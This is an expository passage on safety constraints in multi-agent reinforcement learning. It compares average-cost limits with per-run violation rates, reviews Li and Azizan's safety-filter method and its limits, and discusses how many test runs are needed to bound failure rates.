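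A constrained Markov game limits the average cost over runs, but users often want every run to be safe. In the robot experiments, runs last up to 1,000 steps, each step above a speed limit adds a cost of 1, and the limit on the average total cost per run is 25. A policy could meet this limit by speeding for 25 steps in every run, or by speeding throughout 2.5% of runs and never in the others. *Safe Continuous-time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form* (2026) counts a run as a violation if it breaks a constraint at any time, so the first policy would have a violation rate of 100% and the second a rate of 2.5%.

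Discounting widens the difference. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a collision at step 500 counts less than 1% as much as a collision at the start. SafeDiSTL avoids this by using undiscounted costs. But it counts only the worst violation, so a long violation adds no more to the total than a brief one of the same size.

A designer can limit the probability of an unsafe run within the existing theory. The designer adds a flag to the state that records whether a violation has occurred, and sets the cost to 1 at the first violation and 0 at every other step. Without discounting, the expected total cost equals the probability that a run contains a violation, so a limit of 0.01 allows one unsafe run in a hundred. Allowing no unsafe runs requires a limit of zero, for which the Slater condition fails.

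Li and Azizan handle the strict requirement by restricting actions instead of pricing costs. Let $h(x) \ge 0$ mean that state $x$ is safe. They train a separate joint safety policy $\pi_h$ and compute

$$V_h(x) = \gamma_h \min\{h(x),\ V_h(x')\},$$

where $x'$ is the next state under $\pi_h$ and $\gamma_h$ is a discount factor. If $V_h(x) \ge 0$, the safety policy can keep the team safe forever from $x$. The agents then maximise reward using only actions that lead to such states. In finite games with exact computation, agents who update in turn converge to a constrained Nash equilibrium of this restricted game.

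The safe region that Li and Azizan's method finds may be too small, because the agents also improve the safety policy one at a time. Suppose two robots can carry a beam over an obstacle only if both lift at once. If neither lifts, neither can help by lifting alone, so the method can wrongly classify the state as unsafe. Li and Azizan also state that their neural-network version does not in general keep the strict convergence guarantee. Learned safety filters are also imperfect. S2C's robots still committed a violation in about 10% of simulated games between identical robots.

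A limited number of test runs cannot establish that every run is safe. The epigraph paper uses 100 test runs by default. A system that fails in 3% of runs has about a 5% chance of passing 100 of them without a violation. Ruling out a failure rate of 0.1% with the same confidence takes about 3,000 runs without a violation, and the result holds only for the conditions and other agents tested. Wu and colleagues warn that a policy that stays within its cost budget against the opponents it trained with may exceed it against new ones.
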